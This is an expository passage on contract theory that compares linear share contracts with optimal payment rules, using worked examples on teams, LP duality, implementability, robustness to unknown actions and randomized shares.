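An attempt's reservation value is the amount of pay already in hand at which the agent would be indifferent about making the attempt. If the results are independent, his best plan is to make the attempts in order from highest to lowest reservation value, and to stop when his best result so far pays more than the next reservation value.

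Suppose the recruiter can interview an outside candidate, who costs 1 to assess and is worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, and an internal candidate, who costs 0.5 to assess and is certainly worth 4. If the recruiter's share is α, their reservation values are 10α − 2 and 4α − 0.5. At shares from 1/8 up to 1/4, he interviews only the internal candidate. At 1/4 or more, he interviews the outside candidate first, and the internal candidate only if the outside one is worth 0. This plan produces 7 on average and costs him 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. The firm keeps 3.5 at a share of 1/8 and 5.25 at 1/4, so it offers 1/4.

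The plan can change only at a share where two reservation values cross, or where a reservation value crosses the pay for some result. For n independent attempts with m possible results each, Ezra and colleagues show that the number of shares at which the plan changes grows no faster than n²m, and that the best share can be computed quickly. If the results are correlated, guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard.

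In *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*, Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) let the agent hand over several results. Their example is a firm whose agent researches investments one by one and must deliver a diversified set. The rules on which results can be combined form a matroid, a structure in which picking the best allowed item at each step gives the best allowed set. The number of shares to check still grows only polynomially, but the principal's payoff at each share can be hard to compute.

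Pashkovich and colleagues prove that finding the best share is essentially equivalent to a reliability problem. For rules based on networks, this includes computing the probability that two points become disconnected when links fail at random, which is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem. For nested limits, such as at most two investments per industry and five overall, the best share can be found quickly.

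Linear contracts also simplify tie-breaking. If two plans give the agent the same αR − c, the one that costs him more must also produce more, so the principal prefers it.

The principal can also act sequentially. In *Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026), she hires workers one after another from a fixed budget, so each payment limits what she can offer next.

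### Teams

If several people work on one project, the principal gives each of them a share of the same output. Suppose each worker either works, at a cost of c_i, or doesn't, and that she wants the members of a team S to work. Member i compares working with letting the others carry on without him:

α_i R(S) − c_i ≥ α_i R(S without i).

His minimum share is therefore

α_i = c_i / (R(S) − R(S without i)),

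which is his cost divided by his marginal contribution. This is the same floor as for a single agent, except that his alternative is now to live off his colleagues' work. Anyone outside the team gets a share of 0. If every member receives his minimum share, the team's work is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own choice.

Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.4 if one person works and 0.6 if two do, and that working costs each 0.05. One worker needs a share of 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, which leaves the principal 0.875 × 0.4 = 0.35. In a team of two, each worker adds only 0.2 to the probability of success, so each needs a share of 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. This leaves the principal 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so she hires one person, although two would produce more welfare (0.5 instead of 0.35).

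If one person could do both jobs at a cost of 0.05 each, he would take on the second job at a share of 0.05/(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.25, and the principal would keep 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. With a team, she has to pay that share to each of the two members.

Teams are more profitable for the principal when each member's effort makes the other's more productive. If one person working alone succeeds with probability only 0.2, and two succeed with probability 0.6, each member of the pair adds 0.4 and needs a 0.125 share of output. The principal's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, compared with 0.15 from one worker. But these shares also allow a second equilibrium in which nobody works, because a worker whose colleague does nothing would expect 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025 for an effort that costs 0.05. The principal can rule it out by giving one of them a share of 0.25, which is enough for him to work whatever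 the other does. This reduces her payoff to 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375.

Choosing a team is harder than choosing a single agent's tasks. Feldman reports that finding the best team is NP-hard even when the members' contributions add up, although a fast method can get as close to the best payoff as the principal likes. When returns diminish, fast methods guarantee only a fixed fraction of the best payoff. In that case, a team member needs at least the share he would need alone and adds no more output than he would alone, so hiring only the best single worker guarantees the principal at least 1/n of the payoff from the best team of n.

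Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, let each team member choose among several tasks. As with a single agent, the share that induces a member to do a chosen set of tasks then has an upper limit as well as a lower one, and some combinations of tasks cannot be induced. One member's effort can also depend on another's in ways that complicate the problem.

In their example, Ann can do a task that costs 0.1 or a better one that costs 0.24, and Bob has one task that costs almost nothing. If Bob works, a share of 0.32 gets Ann to do the better task, and the project is certain to succeed. If Bob stops, the project succeeds with probability 3/4 when Ann does the better task and 7/16 when she does the cheaper one. At the same share, the better task gives her 0.32 × 3/4 − 0.24 = 0 and the cheaper one 0.32 × 7/16 − 0.1 = 0.04, so she switches. Without Bob's work,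 the principal would have to give her a share of 0.448 to keep her on the better task.

This makes it risky to cut people from a team to save money, as the methods for simpler teams do. Dütting and colleagues still find a fast method that, given answers to demand queries, secures a fixed fraction of the best payoff in every equilibrium.

The guarantee disappears if the total of the shares is capped, as when a start-up reserves part of its equity for investors. Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues (2025), in *One Action Too Many*, prove that with diminishing returns no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small. This holds even if only one member has a choice between two tasks and everyone else either works or doesn't. If the tasks are gross substitutes, a fast method can again guarantee a fixed fraction, because a worker never does less when his colleagues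 do less.

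## How a share compares with other ways to pay for the same action

Inducing action i with a share costs the principal at least L_iR_i. She could instead set a separate payment for each output, as in the contract that paid 0, 1 and 3 for outputs of 0, 1 and 7. This can sometimes induce the same action for less, even if no payment may be negative.

### The cheapest payments for a target action

Write p_i(y) for the probability that action i produces output y, and t(y) for the payment the principal attaches to that output. To find the minimum payment for a target action i over all non-negative payment rules, she solves a linear program:

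minimise Σ_y p_i(y)t(y)

subject to Σ_y p_i(y)t(y) − c_i ≥ Σ_y p_k(y)t(y) − c_k for every other action k,

and t(y) ≥ 0 for every output y.

The program minimises the expected payment for the target action. The inequality with the costs is the incentive condition, and t(y) ≥ 0 is limited liability. No separate participation constraint is needed as long as the list includes a zero-cost action. A share is the special case t(y) = αy, so the program's minimum payment is at most L_iR_i.

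For action 3 of the running example, the condition against action 2 is

t(1)/6 + 5t(7)/6 − 2 ≥ t(1)/2 + t(7)/2 − 1,

which simplifies to t(7) − t(1) ≥ 3. The cheapest way to satisfy it is to pay 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 from action 3. After costs he gets 0.5 from action 3, 0.5 from action 2 and 0 from action 1, so he takes action 3 by the usual convention.

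| Rule | Pay for 0 | Pay for 1 | Pay for 7 | Expected payment | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cheapest rule | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both rules pay 3 more for an output of 7 than for an output of 1, and this difference makes the agent choose action 3 over action 2. The share also pays him 0.5 under either action, since neither ever produces 0. The principal can drop that 0.5 without changing the agent's choice between them. The agent still earns a rent of 0.5, because action 2 produces 7 half the time.

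No payment rule induces action 2 more cheaply than a share of 1/4, because that share pays the agent exactly his cost of 1 and he would refuse anything less. A principal who can only offer a share earns 3 from either action 2 or action 3, but one who can choose any payments prefers to induce action 3.

### A proof that no rule is cheaper

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which here puts a lower limit on the payment. Choose a non-negative weight λ_k for each alternative action k, multiply the incentive condition against k by λ_k, and add up the results:

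Σ_y t(y) Σ_k λ_k(p_i(y) − p_k(y)) ≥ Σ_k λ_k(c_i − c_k).

If the inner sum on the left is at most p_i(y) for every output y, the whole left side is at most the expected payment. The right side is then a lower bound on what any contract must pay. The dual program looks for the weights that give the highest such bound:

maximise Σ_k λ_k(c_i − c_k)

subject to Σ_k λ_k(p_i(y) − p_k(y)) ≤ p_i(y) for every output y,

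and λ_k ≥ 0 for every other action k.

For action 3, weights of 2.5 on action 2 and 0 on action 1 satisfy the condition at every output. The condition is 0 ≤ 0 for an output of 0, 2.5 × (1/6 − 1/2) = −5/6 ≤ 1/6 for an output of 1, and 2.5 × (5/6 − 1/2) = 5/6 ≤ 5/6 for an output of 7. Any rule that induces action 3 must therefore pay at least 2.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5 in expectation. The principal has a rule that pays exactly this amount, so it is the cheapest possible.

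The weights also show how the payment responds to the agent's costs. If action 3 cost 2.1 instead of 2, the principal would have to pay 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 more. The weight on action 1 is 0 because the agent already prefers action 3 to doing nothing, so a small change in the cost of doing nothing would not affect the payment.

### Which outputs to pay for

An output of 7 is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while an output of 1 is only a third as likely. Economists call these numbers likelihood ratios. If the agent has just two actions, one of them free, the principal can do no better than to pay only for the output with the highest ratio. Dütting and colleagues show that when she pays for a single output y to induce an action with cost c, the expected payment is

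c / (1 − q(y)/p(y)),

where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of y under the costly and the free action. The payment gets closer to the bare cost as the output becomes stronger evidence of work. Dütting and colleagues note in their introduction for computer scientists that the same rule holds if the agent has a third action that is free and certain to produce nothing, as in the running example.

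The book chapter *Contract Theory* (Carroll, 2021) proves a similar result for any number of effort levels. It assumes that every level can produce every output, that higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort, and that extra effort has diminishing returns. Under these conditions, the principal needs to pay only for the highest output. The payment is the extra cost of the target level over the next lower one, divided by the extra probability of the highest output. For action 3, this gives 1/(5/6 − 1/2) = 3.

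Without such conditions she may have to pay for several outputs, but never for more than n − 1. With m possible outputs, the program has m unknown payments, and some cheapest solution satisfies at least m of the inequalities with equality. Only n − 1 of the inequalities are incentive conditions, and the rest require payments to be nonnegative, so at least m − n + 1 payments in that solution are zero.

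### Which actions some contract can induce

For some target actions, the program has no solution because no contract induces them. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, showed that some contract induces action i, with ties broken in its favor, if and only if no mixture of the other actions has the same distribution over outputs and a lower average cost.

Sekiguchi (2001), in *On the Implementability Condition in Agency Models*, explains one half of the condition by treating the mixture as a plan the agent could follow. The plan produces every output with the same probability as the target action, so it earns him the same expected pay under any contract. If the plan costs him less, he prefers it to the target under every contract.

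Sekiguchi finds the other half more surprising: if no such mixture exists, a suitable contract always does. The proof uses the dual. Setting every weight to 0 always satisfies the dual, so if the original program has no solution, the dual's bound can grow without limit. There must then be weights, which the principal could scale up forever, with

Σ_k λ_k(p_i(y) − p_k(y)) ≤ 0 for every output y, and Σ_k λ_k(c_i − c_k) > 0.

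Summing the left-hand inequality over all outputs gives a total of 0, because each action's probabilities sum to 1. The numbers being summed are all non-positive, so each must be 0. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a mixture with exactly the target's distribution and a lower cost.

No share can induce an action if some mixture of the other actions has the same average output and costs the agent less. This rules out the middle action in the example with outputs of 1, 3 and 6. That action still passes Hermalin and Katz's test, because the other two actions never produce 3, so no mixture of them can match its full output distribution.

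Sekiguchi points out that an action passes the test, whatever its cost, if it makes some output more likely than every other action does. Suppose the salesperson's weekend work, which costs 3, produces 7 with probability 11/12 and 1 otherwise, an average of 6.5. No share up to 1 induces it, but a payment of 12 for an output of 7 does. The principal would never offer that, because she would pay 11 on average for an average output of 6.5.

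Dütting and colleagues add a test for contracts under which pay never falls as output rises. Such a contract can induce the target action unless some mixture of actions costs the agent less and is at least as likely as the target to reach every level of output. The middle action passes this test too, because the principal can pay 1 for any output of at least 3, and the agent then nets 0, 0 and −1 from the three actions.

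Hermalin and Katz developed their test for a principal who can see the agent's action but cannot prove it in court. After the agent has acted, and before anyone knows the output, the two can replace a risky contract with a fixed sum. If the principal makes the offer, she can induce any action that passes the test at the same cost as if the contract could specify the action. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, found a mistake in the proof that extended this result to parties who share the bargaining power, and repaired it with a slightly stronger assumption about the bargaining. The repaired result covers only actions that make some set of outputs more likely than every other action does, a stricter condition than the test.

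### Two possible outputs

Suppose the output is either a or b, where b is larger. The agent's choice depends only on the bonus t(b) − t(a), because he gets at least t(a) whatever he does. To induce a costly action, the principal should therefore pay nothing for a and the smallest sufficient bonus for b. A share of α gives the agent a bonus of α(b − a), but it also pays him αa whichever output occurs.

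The lowest share that induces the action costs αa more than the cheapest payment rule, where a is the value of output after a failure, so the two cost the same when failure is worth nothing. In the earlier example, where the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3, the extra cost is 2/3. The principal keeps 1 under the best share, compared with 5/3 under the best contract.

Paying a share of only the output above a avoids the extra cost. The same range of shares induces the action as when the share applies to the whole output, and the minimum payment is L_i(R_i − a).

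The lowest of the three outputs in the running example is 0, so subtracting it changes nothing. But a commission of one half on output above 1 pays 0, 0 and 3, and is the cheapest rule that induces action 3. Dütting and colleagues mention one other common type of contract, the debt contract, which resembles a share but pays nothing for the lowest outputs.

### When the best payment falls as output rises

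The cheapest contract can also look much stranger. In an example from *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, the agent has four actions and six possible outputs, with these probabilities:

| Action | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Expected output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 4.9875 | 2 |
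| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5.0875 | 2.2 |

The optimal contract induces action 3. It pays about 0.15 for an output of 4.9, 3.93 for 5, 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for any other output. The expected payment is 2.04, so the principal keeps 2.95. In the dual, weights of 9/11, 6/11 and 8/11 on actions 1, 2 and 4 give a matching lower bound on the expected payment of (9/11) × 2 + (6/11) × 1 − (8/11) × 0.2 = 2.04.

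Pay falls above an output of 5 because very high outputs are evidence of action 4, which adds 0.1 to output and 0.2 to cost. If the principal paid well for outputs of 5.1 and 5.2, the agent would switch to action 4. The agent therefore earns 3.93 for an output of 5 and nothing for an output of 5.2. As Dütting and colleagues point out, a salesperson with such a contract would gain by hiding or cancelling orders.

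Shares do badly here. Moving from action 1 to action 2 adds 1.4875 to output and 1 to cost, as does moving from action 2 to action 3, so both steps have a breakpoint of 1/1.4875, or about 0.672. Action 2 is therefore incentive compatible only at that share, where the agent breaks the tie by taking action 3, which the principal prefers. Action 4 would need a share of 0.2/0.1 = 2. To get action 3, the principal has to pay 0.672 × 4.9875 = 3.35, which leaves her 1.63. She does better with a share of 0, which induces action 1 and leaves her 2.01.

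The odd shape of the optimal contract accounts for little of the difference between 2.01 and 2.95. If pay may never fall as output rises, the cheapest rule for action 3 pays 2.22 for an output of 4.9 and 2.76 for anything higher, for an expected payment of 2.56. The principal does better by inducing action 4 instead. Only action 4 produces 5.2, so paying 8.8 for that output and nothing otherwise induces it at an expected payment of 2.2, exactly its cost, and leaves her 2.89.

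### The most a share can lose

Suppose the principal can target a different action under each type of contract. Dütting and colleagues prove that the optimal contract then earns her at most N times as much as the best share, where N is the number of actions that some share can induce.

1. At the share L_i, the agent is indifferent between action i and the one before it, so his rent is L_iR_i − c_i = L_iR_{i−1} − c_{i−1}. Because L_i is at most 1, this is no more than W_{i−1}.
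2. The welfare of action i is what the principal keeps at L_i plus the agent's rent. By step 1, W_i ≤ (1 − L_i)R_i + W_{i−1}.
3. Apply this repeatedly, starting from action 1, which is free and has a lowest share of 0. The result is that W_N is at most the sum of (1 − L_i)R_i over all N actions. Each term is what she keeps from one action at its lowest share, so none is larger than her payoff from the best share.
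4. Action N has the highest welfare of all the agent's actions, because a share of 1 induces it. No contract can leave the principal more than W_N, since the agent must at least recover his cost.

In the running example, the three terms are 0, 3 and 3, and their sum of 6 is above the highest welfare, 4. The bound allows the optimal contract to earn up to three times as much as the best linear contract, but here the optimal contract earns 3.5 and the best linear contract earns 3.

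The loss can be arbitrarily close to N. Suppose the agent has three actions that produce 1, 10 and 100 with certainty and cost 0, 8.1 and 97.2.

| Output | Cost | Lowest share | Payment at that share | Rent | Principal keeps | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 0.99 | 99 | 1.8 | 1 | 2.8 |

The lowest share that induces each action leaves the principal 1, so she gains nothing by raising the share to induce a costlier action. But the output reveals the action, so she can instead pay 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise, which leaves her all the welfare, 2.8. If each output is 100 times the one before and the costs are set so that each lowest share still leaves her 1, the most she can get rises to 2.98. With n actions and the same construction, the ratio of her best payoff under any contract to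 her best payoff from a share approaches n as the factor between outputs grows.

A share can leave the principal more if the agent tolerates a small loss. Suppose the agent in the example will take the target action if he loses no more than 1 by doing so, which is 1 per cent of the highest output. A share of about 0.979 then gets him to produce 100 and leaves the principal 2.11 instead of 1. Dütting and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Contracts* that for any tolerance set as a fixed fraction of the highest expected output, some share earns the principal at least a fixed fraction of the highest welfare, however many actions there are.

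### Why many actions are not enough

The example also needs widely spread outputs and costs for shares to do this badly when the agent insists on his best action. Dütting and colleagues sort the inducible actions into bands by expected output, from 1 up to 2, from 2 up to 4, from 4 up to 8, and so on. They show that if K bands contain at least one action, the optimal contract earns at most 2K times as much as the best share.

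The proof repeats the welfare argument with only the most productive action from each band. The step up to that action from the previous band has a slope at least as high as the lowest share that induces the band's least productive action. The outputs of the band's most and least productive actions differ by less than a factor of 2, so the welfare each band adds is less than twice what the principal could keep from its least productive action. If an agent has a thousand actions with outputs between 1 and 8, the actions fall into at most three bands, so the loss is at most a factor of 6.

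A similar argument using bands of cost gives a limit of four times the number of bands. Both limits grow with the logarithm of the spread, and neither could grow much more slowly. For example, with ten actions whose outputs double from 1 to 512, costs can be chosen so that the principal keeps 1 from each action at the lowest share that induces it, but 5.5 under the optimal contract.

The number of possible outputs does not limit the loss in the same way. Suppose that instead of producing 1, 10 or 100 for certain, the three actions produce 100 with probability 1/100, 1/10 or 1, and 0 otherwise. Expected outputs and costs are the same as before, so the best share still leaves the principal 1, and no other contract does better because the only other output is 0. Now suppose the most costly action also has a one in a thousand chance of producing 101 instead of 100. The principal can pay 97,200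 for an output of 101 and nothing for any other output. The agent then expects 97.2 from the most costly action, which is exactly its cost, and the principal keeps about 2.8, compared with about 1.001 under the best share. With more actions, the same construction makes the loss arbitrarily large, even with only three outputs.

Contracts in which pay never falls as output rises, including debt contracts, can also do worse than the best contract by a factor of nearly n − 1. In the example Dütting and colleagues use to prove this, the only cheap way to keep the agent from overworking is to pay a large amount for the second-highest output and nothing for the highest.

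### What the better contract requires

No principal would sign a contract that pays 97,200 for an output of 101 that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, because she would have to know that chance almost exactly. If it were really 9 in 10,000, the agent would expect only 87.48 from the costly action and would take the free one. If it were 11 in 10,000, he would expect 106.92, and she would lose almost 7 on average.

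Even an ordinary optimal contract can fail if the principal misjudges the probabilities of outputs, while a share still induces the same action if she has the expected outputs right. Suppose the usual calls (action 2) in the running example actually produce 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise. Their expected output is still 4, so a share of 1/2 still induces action 3 and leaves the principal 3. Under the contract that pays 3 for an output of 7, the agent now gets 12/7 − 1 = 0.71 from action 2 and 0.5 from action 3, so he makes the usual calls and she keeps 2.29 instead of 3.5. She ends up with 0.71 less than the share would leave her, instead of 0.5 more. An error about costs can hurt under either type of contract, since the cheapest contract usually leaves the agent indifferent between the target and some other action.

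Carroll warns that the principal can do very badly if she has overlooked one of the agent's options. Suppose a salesperson can, at no cost to himself, bring in 100 with probability 0.1 and 90 otherwise. Careful work costs him 1 and raises the probability of 100 to 0.5. The cheapest contract for careful work pays him 2.5 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. It costs the firm 1.25 on average and leaves it 93.75, compared with 91 under the best share, which is 0. But if he can also spend 0.9 on a gamble that brings in 100 half the time and nothing otherwise, he will choose the gamble, because it gives him the same expected bonus as careful work at a lower cost. The firm then keeps only 48.75 on average.

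The best contract can also be hard to compute. A salesperson with 20 products, each of which either sells or doesn't, has more than a million possible outputs, and the principal must set a payment for every one. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the optimal contract in this setting is NP-hard even with three actions. With many actions, it is NP-hard even to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small. To find the best share, the principal needs only each action's cost and expected output, which is the sum of each product's margin times its chance of selling. She could also set a different commission for each product, and the best such commissions are easy to compute too. But Dütting and colleagues show that separate commissions do no better than a single share in the worst case, where the optimal contract still earns n times as much.

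## Setting the share when costs or options are unknown

The principal needs only each action's cost and expected output to find the best share, but she may not know even those. A salesperson usually knows more ways of doing his job than the firm does. In an earlier example, he discovered a method that produces 5 at a cost of 1.2. A firm that didn't know about it and still offered a share of 1/2 would keep 2.5 instead of 3. Other unknown options could reduce its profit further, but a share contract limits how much it can lose.

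### Options the principal does not know about

Suppose the firm knows only that the salesperson can make the usual calls, with an expected output R_0 of 4 and a cost c_0 of 1. He may have any number of other options. Carroll, who first published the argument in 2015, finds the least that a share α can leave the firm:

1. The agent can secure αR_0 − c_0 by making the usual calls.
2. If he does something else, with output R and cost c, he must do at least as well from it, so αR − c ≥ αR_0 − c_0.
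3. His cost cannot be negative, so his pay αR is also at least αR_0 − c_0.
4. The principal keeps (1 − α)R, which is (1 − α)/α times his pay. She therefore keeps at least

(1 − α)/α × (αR_0 − c_0).

This amount is the share's guarantee, the most the firm can be sure of keeping. At a share of 1/2, the usual calls give the agent 1, and the guarantee is also 1. If he has a free option that produces slightly more than 2, he takes it, and the firm keeps slightly more than 1.

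| Share | Firm keeps if he makes the usual calls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |

The guarantee is proportional to the agent's rent from the known action. The rent was only an expense when the principal knew all the options, but here it protects her. The agent will leave the known action only for one that gives him at least as much, and because he is paid a share of output, that action must produce enough output. At the minimum share of 1/4 he earns no rent, so he would leave for a free option that produces almost nothing.

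Multiplying out the guarantee gives R_0 + c_0 − αR_0 − c_0/α. Its derivative with respect to α is zero when

α = √(c_0/R_0),

and the guarantee is then (√R_0 − √c_0)². For the usual calls, this gives a share of 1/2 and a guarantee of (2 − 1)² = 1. The protection costs the firm 1 if the salesperson turns out to have no other options, since a share of 1/4 would then have left it 3 instead of 2.

A principal who knows several actions can calculate the best guarantee from each and offer the share that gives the largest one. In the running example, the largest comes from careful preparation, which has an output of 6 and a cost of 2 and guarantees (√6 − √2)² = 1.07 at a share of about 0.58. A firm that knows all three actions but fears that there are others should therefore offer 0.58, which is more than either of the shares (1/4 and 1/2) that would be best if the list were complete.

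### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll also proved that no contract with non-negative payments guarantees the principal more than the best share does, as long as an output of 0 is possible. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof that any contract can be replaced by a share without lowering the guarantee.

The contract that pays 3 for an output of 7 and nothing otherwise is the cheapest way to induce action 3 when the list of actions is complete. Under this contract, the agent can secure 0.5 from the known actions. The worst unknown action for the principal costs the agent nothing and produces 7 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise. It also gives the agent 0.5, and it leaves the principal (7 − 3)/6 ≈ 0.67.

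The straight line through the payments for the two outputs that this option produces, 0 and 7, has a slope of 3/7. The contract pays 0 for an output of 1, which is below the line. Raising that payment to 3/7 turns the contract into a share of 3/7. This makes the known actions more attractive, and the agent can now secure 12/7 − 1 = 0.71 from the usual calls. The agent will choose an unknown option only if it gives at least as much, so the guarantee rises to 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95.

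For the general case, write U for what the agent can secure from the known actions under a contract t. Finding the worst unknown option is a linear program, and its dual supplies two numbers, λ ≥ 0 and μ, for which the guarantee equals λU + μ and

λt(y) + μ ≤ y − t(y) for every output y.

The inequality rearranges to t(y) ≤ (y − μ)/(1 + λ), so every payment lies on or below a straight line. Raising all the payments to the line cannot lower U, and the inequality still holds, so the guarantee does not fall. The line may include a salary, paid even when output is 0. Removing it saves the principal money without changing what the agent does, and leaves a share of 1/(1 + λ). In the example, λ is 4/3 and μ is 0.

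The worst-case standard is severe because the principal prepares for every conceivable option, however unlikely. According to Dütting and colleagues, Carroll sees the model as a way to make precise how a linear contract can protect a principal who has very little information, not as a literal description. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already suggested in 1987 that robustness might be the real reason linear contracts are popular, although their own case for linear pay relied on repeated effort.

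### Drawing the share at random

Ashwin Kambhampati showed in 2023 that a principal can raise her guarantee above Carroll's by choosing randomly between two shares. The agent sees the chosen share before he acts. Randomizing still helps because he has the same options whichever share is chosen, and an option that hurts the principal badly at one share hurts her less at another.

Suppose the firm knows only about the usual calls and offers a share of 1/4 with probability 0.4 and a share of 1/2 with probability 0.6. On their own, these shares guarantee 0 and 1. Write R(1/4) and R(1/2) for what the agent produces at each. At a share of 1/2 his payoff is at least 1, because he could make the usual calls. It is also no more than the area under his output curve from 0 to 1/2. Since output never falls as the share rises, that area is at most R(1/4)/4 + R(1/2)/4. The two outputs therefore add up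 to at least 4, and the firm keeps on average

0.4 × 3/4 × R(1/4) + 0.6 × 1/2 × R(1/2) = 0.3 × (R(1/4) + R(1/2)) ≥ 1.2.

For example, if the agent takes a free option that produces 2, the firm keeps 1 when the agent's share is 1/2 and 1.5 when it is 1/4.

Kambhampati and colleagues prove that linear contracts are still best when the principal can randomise, which answers a question that Kambhampati's result raised. The principal can replace each contract in any lottery with a linear one, keep the probabilities the same and guarantee at least as much. The proof again raises payments to a straight line, one contract at a time. It is harder than the proof for a single contract because an option that hurts the principal under one contract is also available to the agent under all the others.

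The best lottery draws the share from a continuous range between 0 and some highest share α*. The probability of a share no larger than α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*), so the probability density is proportional to 1/(1 − α). This cancels the fraction 1 − α that the principal keeps. Her average payoff is then the area under the agent's output curve up to α*, divided by −ln(1 − α*). The area is at least what the agent could get from the known action at α*, so she is sure of

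(α*R_0 − c_0)/(−ln(1 − α*)).

For the usual calls, the best α* is about 0.62 and the guarantee is 1.53, about 50% more than the best single share guarantees. The proportional gain is larger when the known action is barely worth its cost. If the action produces 100 at a cost of 81, the best single share is 0.9 and guarantees 1, while the best lottery guarantees about 4.7. Kambhampati and colleagues show that the proportional gain grows without limit as the cost approaches the output.

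The principal doesn't have to commit to the lottery in advance. Against the worst set of options, every share in the range leaves her the same amount, so she has no reason to change the share after the draw. Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts would not raise her guarantee.

Each agent still receives an ordinary linear contract, but the principal has to draw it at random from a continuous range, which Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge adds complexity. The lottery helps only if the agent's options don't depend on the result of the draw. If he could develop the option most damaging to the principal after seeing his share, the best guarantee would again be Carroll's. Kambhampati and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a draw made just before the offer doesn't change what the agent can do.

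### Known averages, unknown probabilities

A principal who knows every action's cost and expected output doesn't need to know the probability of each output level to choose a share. The lowest share that induces each action, and the amount she expects to keep, depend only on the costs and expected outputs.

Dütting and colleagues prove in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* that the best share is then, by the worst-case standard, the best of all contracts with non-negative payments. For any other such contract, there are distributions with the given average outputs under which it earns the principal no more than the best share does. Their proof assumes that an output of 0 is possible. Otherwise, the best contract pays a share of the output above the lowest possible level.

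The proof starts with a straight line from the contract's payment for an output of 0 to its payment for the highest output. If an action produces only these two outputs, its expected payment lies on the line. If every action produced only these two outputs, the contract would work like a salary plus a share. Let i be the action the agent would choose in that case.

- If the contract pays more than the line for some output in between, suppose that action i sometimes produces that output, while the other actions produce only 0 or the highest output. The agent still chooses i, and the principal pays more than the line.
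- If the contract pays less than the line for some output in between, suppose that the other actions sometimes produce that output, while i produces only 0 or the highest. The other actions become less attractive, so the agent still chooses i, and the principal pays exactly what the line gives.

In both cases the principal does no better than with the salary and the share, and she does at least as well if she drops the salary. (If the line slopes downward, a share of 0 is at least as good as the contract.)

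The contract that pays 3 for an output of 7 is an example of this construction. The line has a slope of 3/7, and the payment for an output of 1 is below it. The agent makes the usual calls under a share of 3/7, so suppose that these produce 7 with probability 4/7 and 0 otherwise, while careful preparation keeps its original probabilities. The principal then keeps 2.29 under the contract, as in the previous section, and the same amount under a share of 3/7. The best share leaves her 3 whatever the probabilities.

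The two worst-case theorems recommend different shares. If the principal knows every action available to the agent and each action's average output, she should offer the lowest share that induces the action she wants. If she fears that her list of actions is incomplete, she should offer more than this minimum, because she needs the agent to earn some rent.

### One share for many agents

A firm often offers the same commission to salespeople who differ. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies agents who differ in their cost per unit of effort, θ. Each agent knows their own θ, but the principal knows only how θ is distributed. Suppose that in the running example the usual calls take one unit of effort and careful preparation takes two. The lowest shares that induce them are then θ/4 and θ/2.

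If half of the salespeople have a θ of 1 and half have a θ of 1.5, the firm's choices are:

| Share | Salespeople with θ = 1 | Salespeople with θ = 1.5 | Firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Usual calls | Nothing | 1.5 |
| 3/8 | Usual calls | Usual calls | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | Careful preparation | Usual calls | 2.5 |
| 3/4 | Careful preparation | Careful preparation | 1.5 |

If the firm could tell the two groups apart, it would offer a share of 1/4 or 1/2 to the first and 3/8 to the second, and keep 2.75 on average. It could also offer a menu of contracts and let each salesperson choose. Alon and colleagues compare the best single share with the best menu and with the highest welfare the agents could produce.

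An agent with unit cost θ and share α behaves as if he owned the whole output and had unit cost θ/α, because dividing his payoff by α doesn't change which action is best for him. For example, an agent with unit cost 1 and a share of 1/2 works as hard as an owner with unit cost 2.

This gives a lower limit on what a share earns. Take the fraction q of agents with the lowest costs, and let θ_q be the highest cost among them. At a share of α, each of them produces at least as much as an owner with a unit cost of θ_q/α would. That output is at least as large as the welfare that any agent with a still higher cost could create. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of it. So if agents with unit costs above θ_q/α account for a fraction η of the highest possible welfare, she earns at least

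(1 − α) × q × η

of that welfare, however many actions there are.

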